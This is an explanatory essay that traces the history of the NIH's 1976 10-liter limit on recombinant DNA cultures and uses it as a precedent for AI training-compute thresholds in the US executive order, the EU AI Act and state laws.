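# The NIH 10-liter rule as a precedent for AI compute thresholds

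## The 1976 rule and why it used volume

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources in the laboratory and copy inside a living host cell. The guidelines' 10-liter rule barred researchers from growing certain recombinant cultures in volumes above 10 liters unless the NIH's advisory committee made an exception. The rule used volume because it was easy to measure, and nobody at the time could measure how dangerous such a culture was.

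Since 2023, laws and orders on artificial intelligence have set similar thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Liters and FLOP both serve as risk proxies, easily measured quantities that stand in for a risk that is hard to measure. Whether the 1976 rule is a guide for AI depends first on what it required, which was narrower than the usual short description of it.

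### Recombinant DNA and containment

In a typical experiment of the period, a researcher cut DNA from two organisms with enzymes that left rejoinable ends. The researcher then attached a fragment of the foreign DNA to a vector, a small carrier such as a virus or a plasmid (a piece of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome), and put the result into a host cell, usually the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As the bacterium divided, every descendant carried the foreign fragment, so growing a flask of bacteria produced many copies of it.

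The worry was that such organisms might escape and cause disease or upset the environment. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), which reprints the Guidelines, states that there was no known case in which the technique had created a hazardous agent. The introduction to the Guidelines says the hazards "may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but could not be known without experimental data. The committee did vote on one disputed precaution, for DNA from the embryos and germ cells of cold-blooded vertebrates, and settled it by eight votes to four.

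Since they could not measure the danger, the drafters concentrated on keeping organisms in. They called this containment, and it came in two kinds.

Physical containment had four levels. At P1, people worked on open benches with ordinary microbiological hygiene, in a room that the public could enter. P2 limited access during experiments and required safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of airborne droplets. P3 required cabinets for all work with open vessels, in a laboratory with controlled entry and inward airflow. P4 required a separate building or a sealed zone with air locks, showers and treatment of exhaust air, of the kind used for the most dangerous known microbes.

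Biological containment relied on the weakness of the organism. The NIH defined three levels, EK1 to EK3, for *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had kept for decades and that does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK1 covered existing K-12 strains with suitable vectors. For EK2, scientists had to genetically weaken the host or vector until the inserted DNA had no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 systems met the EK2 standard and had their performance confirmed by tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The NIH assigned each permitted experiment both a physical and a biological containment level. Experiments with random fragments of bird DNA, for example, required P3 and EK2.

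### Where the ten liters came from

The 10-liter figure is older than the Guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA could go ahead after a partial, voluntary pause. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) then turned the conference's report into formal guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

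Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), who organized the conference, proposed in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment, and that the standards should start strict and loosen as knowledge improved. They wrote briefly and tentatively about scale, suggesting that the same experiment was probably more dangerous in a large volume than in a small one and so needed tighter containment. The 10-liter figure appears in their list of a few kinds of experiment that nobody should attempt yet.

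Two drafts of the *Summary Statement* survive in the collections of the National Library of Medicine. One lists "very large scale experiments" with recombinant DNA able to make potentially harmful products among the experiments to defer, but gives no volume. In the other, the same item reads "large scale experiments (more than 10 liters of culture)". Neither draft is dated, but the one with the number is much closer to the final text, so it is very probably the later one. The final statement, which the National Academy of Sciences approved on May 20, 1975, keeps the 10 liters.

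Another item in the list changed in the same way. The draft without the number would defer work with DNA from "highly pathogenic organisms", while the draft with the number refers to a class in the federal government's list of disease agents. The drafters seem to have been replacing adjectives with terms a reader could look up or measure. They also dropped the word "very" when they added the figure, probably because 10 liters is only about a bucketful.

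None of the three versions contains a reason for choosing 10 liters. Berg and colleagues explained in one sentence why scale should matter, but not why the limit should be 10 liters rather than 5 or 50, and the NIH later discussed the limit without explaining the figure. The most natural guess is that a round number seemed good enough to separate laboratory work from production.

The RAC spent more than a year on its own text. It first met in San Francisco right after Asilomar, went through three competing versions of the Guidelines, and voted on them item by item at La Jolla in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, released the final Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They kept the 10-liter figure but changed the wording around it.

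### What the rule covered

The text in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, lists the duties of the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. One is to apply to the RAC for approval of "large scale experiments with recombinant DNAs known to make harmful products". The text defines large scale in parentheses as "more than 10 liters of culture".

The 1976 limit of 10 liters applied only where researchers knew that the recombinant DNA made something harmful. A 50-liter culture of bacteria with a harmless, well-studied gene fell outside it, although the ordinary P and EK containment levels still applied. The limit was much narrower than people often describe it, as a rule that anyone growing more than 10 liters of recombinant organisms needed a permit.

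Within its narrow scope, the rule was also stricter than a permit system. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, the biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) listed the experiments it covered among those that scientists were to defer, along with work with the genes for botulinus toxin and the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. The experiments were prohibited by default, but the RAC could make exceptions for particular ones of "direct societal benefit" if the researchers used appropriate equipment. Applicants therefore had to show that the work was worth doing at that size, as well as that they could handle it safely.

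The benefit test fits what people hoped to do with large cultures. The NIH's impact statement mentions bacteria that might produce human insulin, growth hormone or a clotting factor for hemophilia, all costly or scarce. Fredrickson also used insulin as an example of a possible hazard, because a bacterium that made it could be useful inside a vessel but a nuisance or a danger if it could live in nature. The rule's wording left it to judgment whether such a bacterium counted as one "known to make harmful products." The question was not yet pressing, because nobody had shown that bacteria could efficiently make proteins from the genes of complex organisms.

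The word "known" made the NIH's rule narrower than the wording of the Asilomar organizers, who had written of DNA able to make "potentially harmful" products. In a "shotgun" experiment, for example, a researcher inserts random fragments of an organism's whole DNA into bacteria. Critics thought these experiments riskier than most because nobody knew which genes were in the mixture. But this also meant that the products were not known to be harmful, so on a plain reading the volume limit did not apply. The rule used volume as a proxy only when the product was known to be harmful and the remaining uncertainty was how much might escape and what would happen to it.

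The limit was contentious from the start. Some investigators argued that special procedures and facilities could contain larger volumes safely, so the NIH listed the limit among the controversial parts of the Guidelines. Officials did not dispute the argument, but replied that the rule made the RAC responsible for judging whether the containment was adequate. The NIH later changed the rule's scope and procedure, but the version summarized in UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* still has a category for cultures above 10 liters.

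### Why more volume meant more risk

The impact statement lists ten factors that affect the danger of an experiment, including the hazard of the source organism, the purity of the DNA, and the ability of host and vector to survive in nature. Volume is not on the list. A thousand liters of a harmful culture contain the same organism as one liter, but an accident can release more cells.

That number mattered to the safety case for ordinary K-12 strains. According to Singer, the Guidelines treated these strains as moderately safe because they were unlikely to spread after a laboratory accident involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. In a dense culture, a thousand bacteria fit in a droplet too small to see. The argument therefore applied to a trace of culture on a glove or a small amount of aerosol, but it gave little reason to think a burst tank would be safe.

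Large vessels were also harder to contain physically. P2 and P3 relied on safety cabinets. The NIH estimated that a good cabinet could cut a worker's potential exposure by a factor of 10,000, but a production tank does not fit inside one. For vessels past a certain size, researchers would need different equipment, which the laboratories had less experience using.

A rough calculation shows how much work volume can do as a proxy. The figures are an illustration and do not come from the 1976 documents, except for the EK2 survival standard. Assume that a culture holds 10⁹ cells per milliliter and that all of it escapes. Ten liters then release 10¹³ cells, and a 10,000-liter tank releases 10¹⁶. Compare a host that just meets the EK2 standard, with one cell in 10⁸ surviving, and a hardier host of which one cell in 100 survives. (Strictly, the standard concerned the survival of a gene on the vector;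 the example treats that as the survival of the cell.)

| Volume | Cells released | Survivors, EK2 host (1 in 10⁸) | Survivors, hardier host (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 liters | 10¹³ | 10⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| 10,000 liters | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

A thousand times the volume leaves a thousand times as many survivors, so volume does track the risk. But the choice of host changes the number of survivors by a factor of a million. Ten liters of the hardier host leave a thousand times as many survivors as 10,000 liters of the crippled one, yet only the larger culture would exceed the 10-liter limit.

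Growth after escape weakens the proxy further, because the outcome then depends far more on the organism's biology than on the size of the vessel it came from. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so if the survivors divide once an hour, the 10⁵ from the small culture become 10⁸ in ten hours. If they compete badly, they dwindle. In an example the NIH worked through, a new organism starts as 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart. It falls to one part in a million after 207 generations, which the NIH put at about eight days.

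The NIH did in a sense set a limit on survival, with EK2, but in 1976 that limit was very hard to apply. Fredrickson thought it was too early to standardize the tests. The RAC had approved its first EK2 system only that April, and by January 1977 the certified list consisted of one bacterial strain with either of two plasmids, plus one modified virus. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system. A volume limit needed no tests, because a scientist knew the volume before the experiment began and an inspector could read it off the equipment.

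The NIH also considered judging every project separately, without general rules. Officials thought a committee could keep up with new information, but they objected that reviews would take enormous time, that qualified people would be hard to find, and that decisions might be arbitrary. The 10-liter rule was a compromise between general rules and case-by-case review. It used a crude number to pick out a small group of experiments, and a committee could then examine the organism, equipment and purpose of each one. Much of the crudeness was tolerable because the number alone did not have to decide whether an experiment could proceed.

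### Who had to obey it

The Guidelines bound scientists who worked in the NIH's own laboratories or under its grants and contracts. The penalty for breaking them was the loss of NIH funding. Formally, the duties fell on the university or institute that held the grant. It also had to set up a local biohazards committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, to certify facilities and training. This committee could not approve cultures above the 10-liter limit because the RAC handled those requests.

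Some commentators wanted binding federal regulations instead. Fredrickson left the possibility open but stressed that the Guidelines had to remain easy to change as evidence came in. The NIH noted that legislation would be slow to pass and relatively inflexible. As a result, the Guidelines did not bind private industry. Fredrickson met company representatives on June 2, 1976, three weeks before the release. The drug industry's trade association agreed to form a committee to review the Guidelines, and Fredrickson hoped that firms would adopt them voluntarily.

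Under the Guidelines, a university laboratory with an NIH grant had to ask the RAC before growing more than 10 liters of a harmful recombinant culture, but a company that paid for its own research did not. This gap was especially awkward for a rule about volume, because drug companies were the most likely to want large tanks if bacteria could be made to produce insulin or growth hormone. Berg and colleagues had warned at Asilomar that serious problems might arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

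## How the rule was relaxed

The NIH relaxed the 10-liter rule over about 15 years but kept the limit at 10 liters. It changed which organisms the limit covered, who could approve larger cultures, and what precautions those cultures required.

### The revision of 1978

Fredrickson thought the Guidelines needed revision within six months of their release. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he wrote that the molecular biologists who drafted them should have brought in experts on infection, who understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The NIH had also failed to include a procedure for changing the rules, which left them practically frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced.

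People in industry had a similar complaint. Irving Johnson, a vice president for research at the drug company Eli Lilly, thought that too few people at Asilomar knew about large-scale fermentation, in which companies grow microbes in tanks. His *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) also gives a reason for the 10-liter figure, which the documents of 1975 and 1976 do not. He wrote that people took 10 liters to be about the most a laboratory could conveniently handle with ordinary centrifuges, the machines that spin cells out of a liquid. He wrote this eight years later, as a critic of the limit, and cited no document. But his explanation is plausible, and it would mean the number reflected the equipment of 1975 and had little to do with a level of danger.

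The case for loosening the rules rested mostly on findings about K-12 itself. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to pool old and new findings about the strain. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), by the NIH official Bernard Talbot, reports that they agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen, an organism that causes disease. The consultant Geoffrey Karny explained the reasoning in *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety* (1986), a report for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). To make a pathogen, a scientist would have to change more than one or two genes, and such changes would generally leave the organism less able to survive.

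Experience also supported relaxing the rule. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Most of those cultures were presumably small, since the limit discouraged large ones. The record was therefore better evidence about the organism than about what would happen if a large tank burst.

The NIH published its revised Guidelines on December 22, 1978, and they took effect on January 2, 1979. They lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. They also set out a process for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, the NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee would vote on it in public, and the NIH director would decide. The NIH then amended the Guidelines about every three months.

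The 10-liter rule, by contrast, seems to have become broader. In 1976 it covered only recombinant DNA "known to make harmful products". Talbot describes the 1978 version as requiring the NIH director's approval for "certain" experiments above 10 liters, and companies went on to seek approval for insulin, growth hormone, interferon and somatostatin (another hormone). This suggests that the rule now covered any recombinant culture that nobody had yet shown to be harmless. The evidence is not conclusive, because an official could have called a bacterium that made a powerful hormone harmful under the old wording too. If the rule did widen, the burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to grow the large culture.

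### Insulin and the first exceptions

Lilly had made insulin since the 1920s from pig and cattle pancreases, which it got from the meat industry. The US supply of these glands fell sharply between 1970 and 1975, while the number of Americans using insulin grew by 5 or 6 percent a year. Lilly hired a new California company, Genentech, to work on making insulin with bacteria. In September 1978 the two companies announced that K-12 bacteria could make human insulin, but only in laboratory amounts.

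In June 1979 Lilly became the first to apply for an exception to the 10-liter rule. The RAC recommended approval in September, and a month later Fredrickson allowed the company to use 150-liter containers. Before the NIH allowed 2,000 liters in 1980, Lilly submitted detailed specifications for its equipment, monitoring and operating procedures, and a group from the RAC and the NIH visited the plant. By early 1983 Lilly was routinely using 10,000-gallon fermentors, which hold about 38,000 liters, or nearly 3,800 times the original limit. By then, regulators in four countries, including the United States, had approved Lilly's insulin for sale.

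As a private company, Lilly applied voluntarily. In January 1980 the NIH added a formal procedure for such applications, with protection for trade secrets. Companies could also register their own institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) with the NIH, and 51 had done so by 1983. Firms had good reason to cooperate, since Congress had considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone and some cities had passed their own rules.

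In January 1980, some critics who thought the exceptions were premature urged Patricia Harris, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, to hold them back until scientists had done experiments on the risks of large-scale production. They wanted to know what would happen if factories put large quantities of recombinant organisms into sewers, and how the hormones and other active proteins would affect people and the environment. They also asked for tests on wild strains of *E. coli* and cited a finding that recombinant DNA could survive for four days in sewage and the human gut. In addition, they wanted the government to make the Guidelines compulsory for industry.

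The objection was reasonable because the Falmouth consensus was about infection. A strain that could not cause disease might still do harm if it settled in someone's gut and made insulin there. An NIH workshop in April 1980 discussed this possibility and the safety of workers in fermentation plants. According to Johnson, most participants saw little or no risk. Johnson and Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School then submitted a favorable paper on K-12 and industrial equipment to a federal committee, and government workplace-safety inspectors reported favorably on Lilly's facilities. Lilly had an interest in the result, so the inspections are stronger evidence than its own paper.

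The NIH let production grow without the experimental program the critics had asked for. It relied on what it knew about the organism and the equipment, and direct evidence about large cultures came mainly from the exceptions themselves. In 1982, a working group of federal health agencies judged that the microbes posed minimal hazards because companies used weakened strains. The group was more worried about workers' exposure to the biologically active products, and it recommended medical surveillance. As late as 1986, UNIDO's report described risk assessment for large-scale work as being at "a very early stage", though it also reported no known harm to workers or neighbors.

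In April 1980 the NIH also published recommendations on physical containment for large-scale work. They were not formally part of the Guidelines, but companies used them as a model for their applications. Until then, applicants had to propose precautions without a federal standard for cultures of that size.

### Approval moves to local committees

By this time the NIH was quickly loosening its general rules. Judith Johnson estimated in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), written for the Congressional Research Service, that about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used the K-12 strain. The NIH lowered the containment requirements for many of these experiments in January 1980 and exempted research with the strain in July 1981.

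David Baltimore, one of the organizers of Asilomar, wanted to go further. In April 1981 he and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC rejected their proposal, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a plan by Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on revision. Her plan kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding but sorted experiments by whether they needed review from the NIH or only from a local committee. The NIH published the plan that April.

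The NIH probably stopped reviewing most cultures above 10 liters at this point. It had certainly done so by the November 1984 edition, which placed large cultures in the class that needed only an IBC's approval before work began. The local committee could now also decide on the containment, guided by an appendix that described three levels for large-scale work.

An IBC needed at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. But the institution appointed the committee, so a company could now get approval for a large tank from a committee it had set up. The NIH had reasons to accept this. Reviewing industrial applications had led the RAC to hold closed sessions on companies' confidential data, and the RAC had never wanted to supervise industry.

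The NIH kept the most dangerous products under national review. Under the 1984 edition, researchers who wanted to clone genes for certain toxins lethal to vertebrates still needed RAC review and NIH approval, whatever the size of the culture. The NIH now regulated harmful products separately from large volumes, and applied the stricter procedure only to the products.

### The debate of October 1990

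At a RAC meeting on October 16, 1990, Mark Foglesong of Eli Lilly pointed out that universities could by then buy 14- or 15-liter equipment off the shelf. Ten liters was therefore no longer the most that an ordinary laboratory could handle, if it ever had been.

NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) record that committee member Monica Riley presented a revision of Appendix K, the part of the Guidelines on large-scale containment. The revision would keep the 10-liter threshold but add a fourth, less strict set of conditions for organisms that experience had shown to be safe. These conditions were called Good Large Scale Practice (GLSP). The original name was Good Industrial Large-Scale Practice, but a subcommittee had dropped "Industrial" because the appendix also applied to universities.

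Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, opposed the change. She argued that it would shift the RAC's attention from small-scale research to industrial operations, and that these were not the RAC's job. Leonard Post, another member, replied that many companies had voluntarily followed the Guidelines for years and that the Guidelines had become the industry's code of practice. Riley added that most large research campuses had their own fermentation facilities. But she had no figures for how much large-scale research was done at universities, and the chairman, Gerard McGarrity, did not know how many of their facilities grew recombinant organisms.

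Goldburg also feared that companies using biotechnology to make chemicals might use GLSP to get around rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was writing for them. Riley answered that the Guidelines were not regulations and explicitly left other agencies' rules in force. The EPA's representative, Elizabeth Milewski, asked that the agencies work together to make their approaches consistent.

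Goldburg also objected that some of the GLSP conditions were vague and environmentally unwise, and the committee's position was weaker on this point. The condition on waste required only that facilities follow applicable environmental regulations, and Goldburg said the EPA had never extended its waste rules to infectious material. "You can put just about anything down the drain you want," she told the meeting. If she was right, the GLSP condition on discharges added very little.

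The committee voted 20 to 0, with no abstentions, to advance the revision. Staff still had to make the revision's summary table consistent with the text, and the subcommittee was to check the result before the full RAC considered it again. The NIH adopted the new Appendix K in 1991.

### What GLSP requires

GLSP depends on the properties of the organism. *Appendix K* takes its criteria from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that had issued recommendations on recombinant DNA safety in 1986. The criteria cover each part of the recombinant organism:

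- The host must not cause disease or carry contaminating agents such as viruses. It must also have a long history of safe large-scale use, or built-in limits that let it grow well in a tank but survive poorly, and without harmful effects, outside.
- The finished organism must be harmless to health and the environment, and as safe in a large tank as the unmodified host.
- The vector and inserted DNA must be well understood, free of known harmful sequences and as small as practical. They should not move easily into other organisms, spread resistance to important drugs, or make the inserted DNA more stable in the environment unless its purpose requires that.

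The second alternative for the host resembles the EK2 standard but sets no measurable survival rate. The GLSP criteria leave more to the local committee's judgment, and the committee can draw on years of experience with the host.

An organism that qualifies requires only basic precautions. The facility must have written instructions, trained staff, washing facilities, suitable clothing and a plan for spills, and it must keep workers' exposure at a level that does not harm them. Other organisms fall under one of three stricter levels, which correspond to the biosafety levels (BL1 to BL3) that had replaced the P levels for laboratory work.

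| Main requirement above 10 liters | GLSP | BL1-Large Scale | BL2-Large Scale | BL3-Large Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed vessel or similar containment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kill organisms before removing culture fluid (with some exceptions) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter or treat exhaust gas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the vessel's containment with the host organism | No | No | Yes | Yes |
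| Separate controlled area with a double-door entry | No | No | No | Yes |

Appendix K has no standard conditions for organisms that need the highest laboratory level, BL4. The NIH would set those case by case, much as it once did for every culture covered by the 10-liter rule.

Once a culture passes 10 liters, its exact size doesn't affect which of these levels applies. A 20-liter culture of an organism that qualifies for GLSP gets the same conditions as a 20,000-liter culture, while 11 liters of a BL3 organism need the full set of precautions. The threshold still matters for harmless strains. Appendix K recommends GLSP for organisms such as those exempt from the Guidelines at laboratory scale, so a researcher who can grow a small flask of K-12 without review is subject to the Guidelines when growing more than 10 liters.

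### Limits in other countries

The UK also set its threshold at 10 liters. Officials reviewed larger projects case by case. They reasoned that scaling up meant moving from manipulating genes to using the resulting organism, which called for a different assessment. The British guidelines covered companies as well as universities, and an employer who ignored them risked prosecution under workplace-safety law.

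Japan set its limit at 20 liters but was stricter than the NIH about exceptions. The Ministry of Education rarely granted them, so the limit nearly prohibited larger-scale work until late 1983, when Japan allowed most of it under two levels of containment. By then Lilly was using its 10,000-gallon fermentors in the United States. The choice between 10 and 20 liters almost certainly didn't reflect a measured difference in risk, since a growing bacterial population doubles with each division.

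Japan has kept a volume threshold. The *Ministerial Ordinance Providing Containment Measures to Be Taken in Type 2 Use*, in force since February 2004, defines large-scale experiments as those using culture equipment with a total capacity of 20 liters or more. As in the United States, the required containment then depends on the organism, and is lighter for approved combinations of host and vector that carry well-understood, harmless DNA.

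The European Community used the 10-liter figure more loosely. Its 1990 directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms distinguished small-scale research and teaching from other operations. It gave a culture volume of 10 liters or less only as an example of small scale, so national authorities did not have to treat it as a strict limit.

### The rule today

The 10-liter figure remains in the NIH Guidelines. "Experiments Involving More than 10 Liters of Culture" was section III-C-6 in 1994 (Federal Register, 1994) and is section III-D-6 in the April 2024 edition. A researcher must get an IBC's approval before starting such an experiment. The committee decides on the containment, using Appendix K where appropriate.

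Appendix K does not specify whether the 10-liter limit applies to each vessel or to all the culture in a project. A laboratory with two 6-liter cultures could be above or below the limit, depending on how its committee reads the rule. The American limit clearly applies to the volume of culture, whereas the Japanese limit applies to the capacity of the equipment. A 25-liter fermentor holding 8 liters of culture is therefore below the limit in the United States but above it in Japan.

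## How AI compute thresholds work

Compute thresholds, like volume limits, depend on exactly what people measure, but compute can't be checked by looking at a vessel. A developer has to estimate how many operations a training run will take, often before it starts, and lawmakers have to specify which operations count.

### Estimating compute before a run

Most large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. As training proceeds, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For a typical model, the training compute C is roughly:

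C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, N should be the number of parameters in use.

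Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵. If the company doubles the tokens to 30 trillion, the total rises to 1.8 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold, even though the model is the same size.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reaches. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks.

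The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For the company in the example, the true figure could then be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company could be over the threshold without knowing it. The Commission therefore expects developers with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute during training and afterward.

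For the 10²⁵ threshold, the EU counts nearly all the compute that adds to a model's abilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. When a new model is trained on an older model's outputs, a method called distillation, the compute used to train the older model does not count either.

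In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for counting only the compute used in the main training run. They found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent, and noted that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The EU and California also count fine-tuning compute.

### The main thresholds

| Threshold | Legal effect | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
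|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110: 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer must report | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
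| EU guidelines: 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | Model probably counts as general-purpose | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Non-binding guidance |
| EU guidelines: a third of the original model's compute | Company that modifies the model probably becomes its provider | Duties for the modified model | Non-binding guidance |
| California SB 53: 10²⁶ operations | "Frontier" model | Publish a report on each model, report serious incidents; more for large companies | In force |
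| New York RAISE Act: 10²⁶ operations | "Frontier" model | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### The US executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Under Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that people could also use to cause serious harm. The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. These included tests of whether a model could copy itself, find flaws in software or help someone make a biological weapon. Companies did not need government approval to train or release a model.

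The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Section 4.2 gives no reason for either number. The lower threshold was probably chosen because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than general language models but could be more directly useful for designing a dangerous organism.

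The order also required owners of a computing cluster in one data center to report it if its machines had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would reach the 10²⁶-operation limit in about 12 days. The cluster rule let the government learn who could train a very large model, even if they had not announced one.

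All these figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was then to update regularly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had not passed a replacement threshold by December 2026.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow from the EU threshold to the American one in about 20 months.

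The EU AI Act's threshold is based on capability, and the Act treats training compute as evidence of it. The Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. A model falls in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

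The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

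A provider can contest the presumption when it gives notice. It must show, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Safeguards do not help its case, since the Commission regards them as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the class, but the provider must give notice again if the facts change substantially.

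The Commission's standard for "most advanced" changes as models improve, and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model barely passes 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore have a better case in 2026 than in 2024, since the leading models have improved so much.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and how many businesses and individuals use the model. A small model with unusual abilities or a very wide reach could face the same duties as a large one. Its provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but must give new reasons.

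The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the purpose of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as "to capture the most advanced models", which at the time came from a handful of companies. This explains why the threshold was near the top of the range of training compute in 2024, but it does not identify a danger that begins at that level. It also means the threshold goes out of date as more companies train larger models.

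### Pressure to change the EU figure

Article 51 of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for instance when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the whole Act. It can also add other benchmarks and indicators.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on a report about an internal note. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably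 cross the threshold in the coming months. If they do, it will no longer identify only the few most advanced models, and the Commission will have to spend time on many that are much less advanced.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because technical standards for other sections of the law were late, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The amendment did not change the compute threshold, which is still listed as 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the text as of July 27, 2026.

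The Commission gained its enforcement powers a few days later, on August 2, 2026. Providers had owed the duties since August 2, 2025, but officials could not punish violations during the first year. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

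The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few staff, it matters a good deal whether the threshold covers five models or fifty.

### The lower EU figure and modified models

The AI Act also places lighter duties on providers of all general-purpose models, including those that pose no systemic risk. Providers must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act defines general-purpose models by their generality and their ability to perform many different tasks, without a numerical threshold.

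Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission will normally consider a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will use them when it enforces the AI Act.

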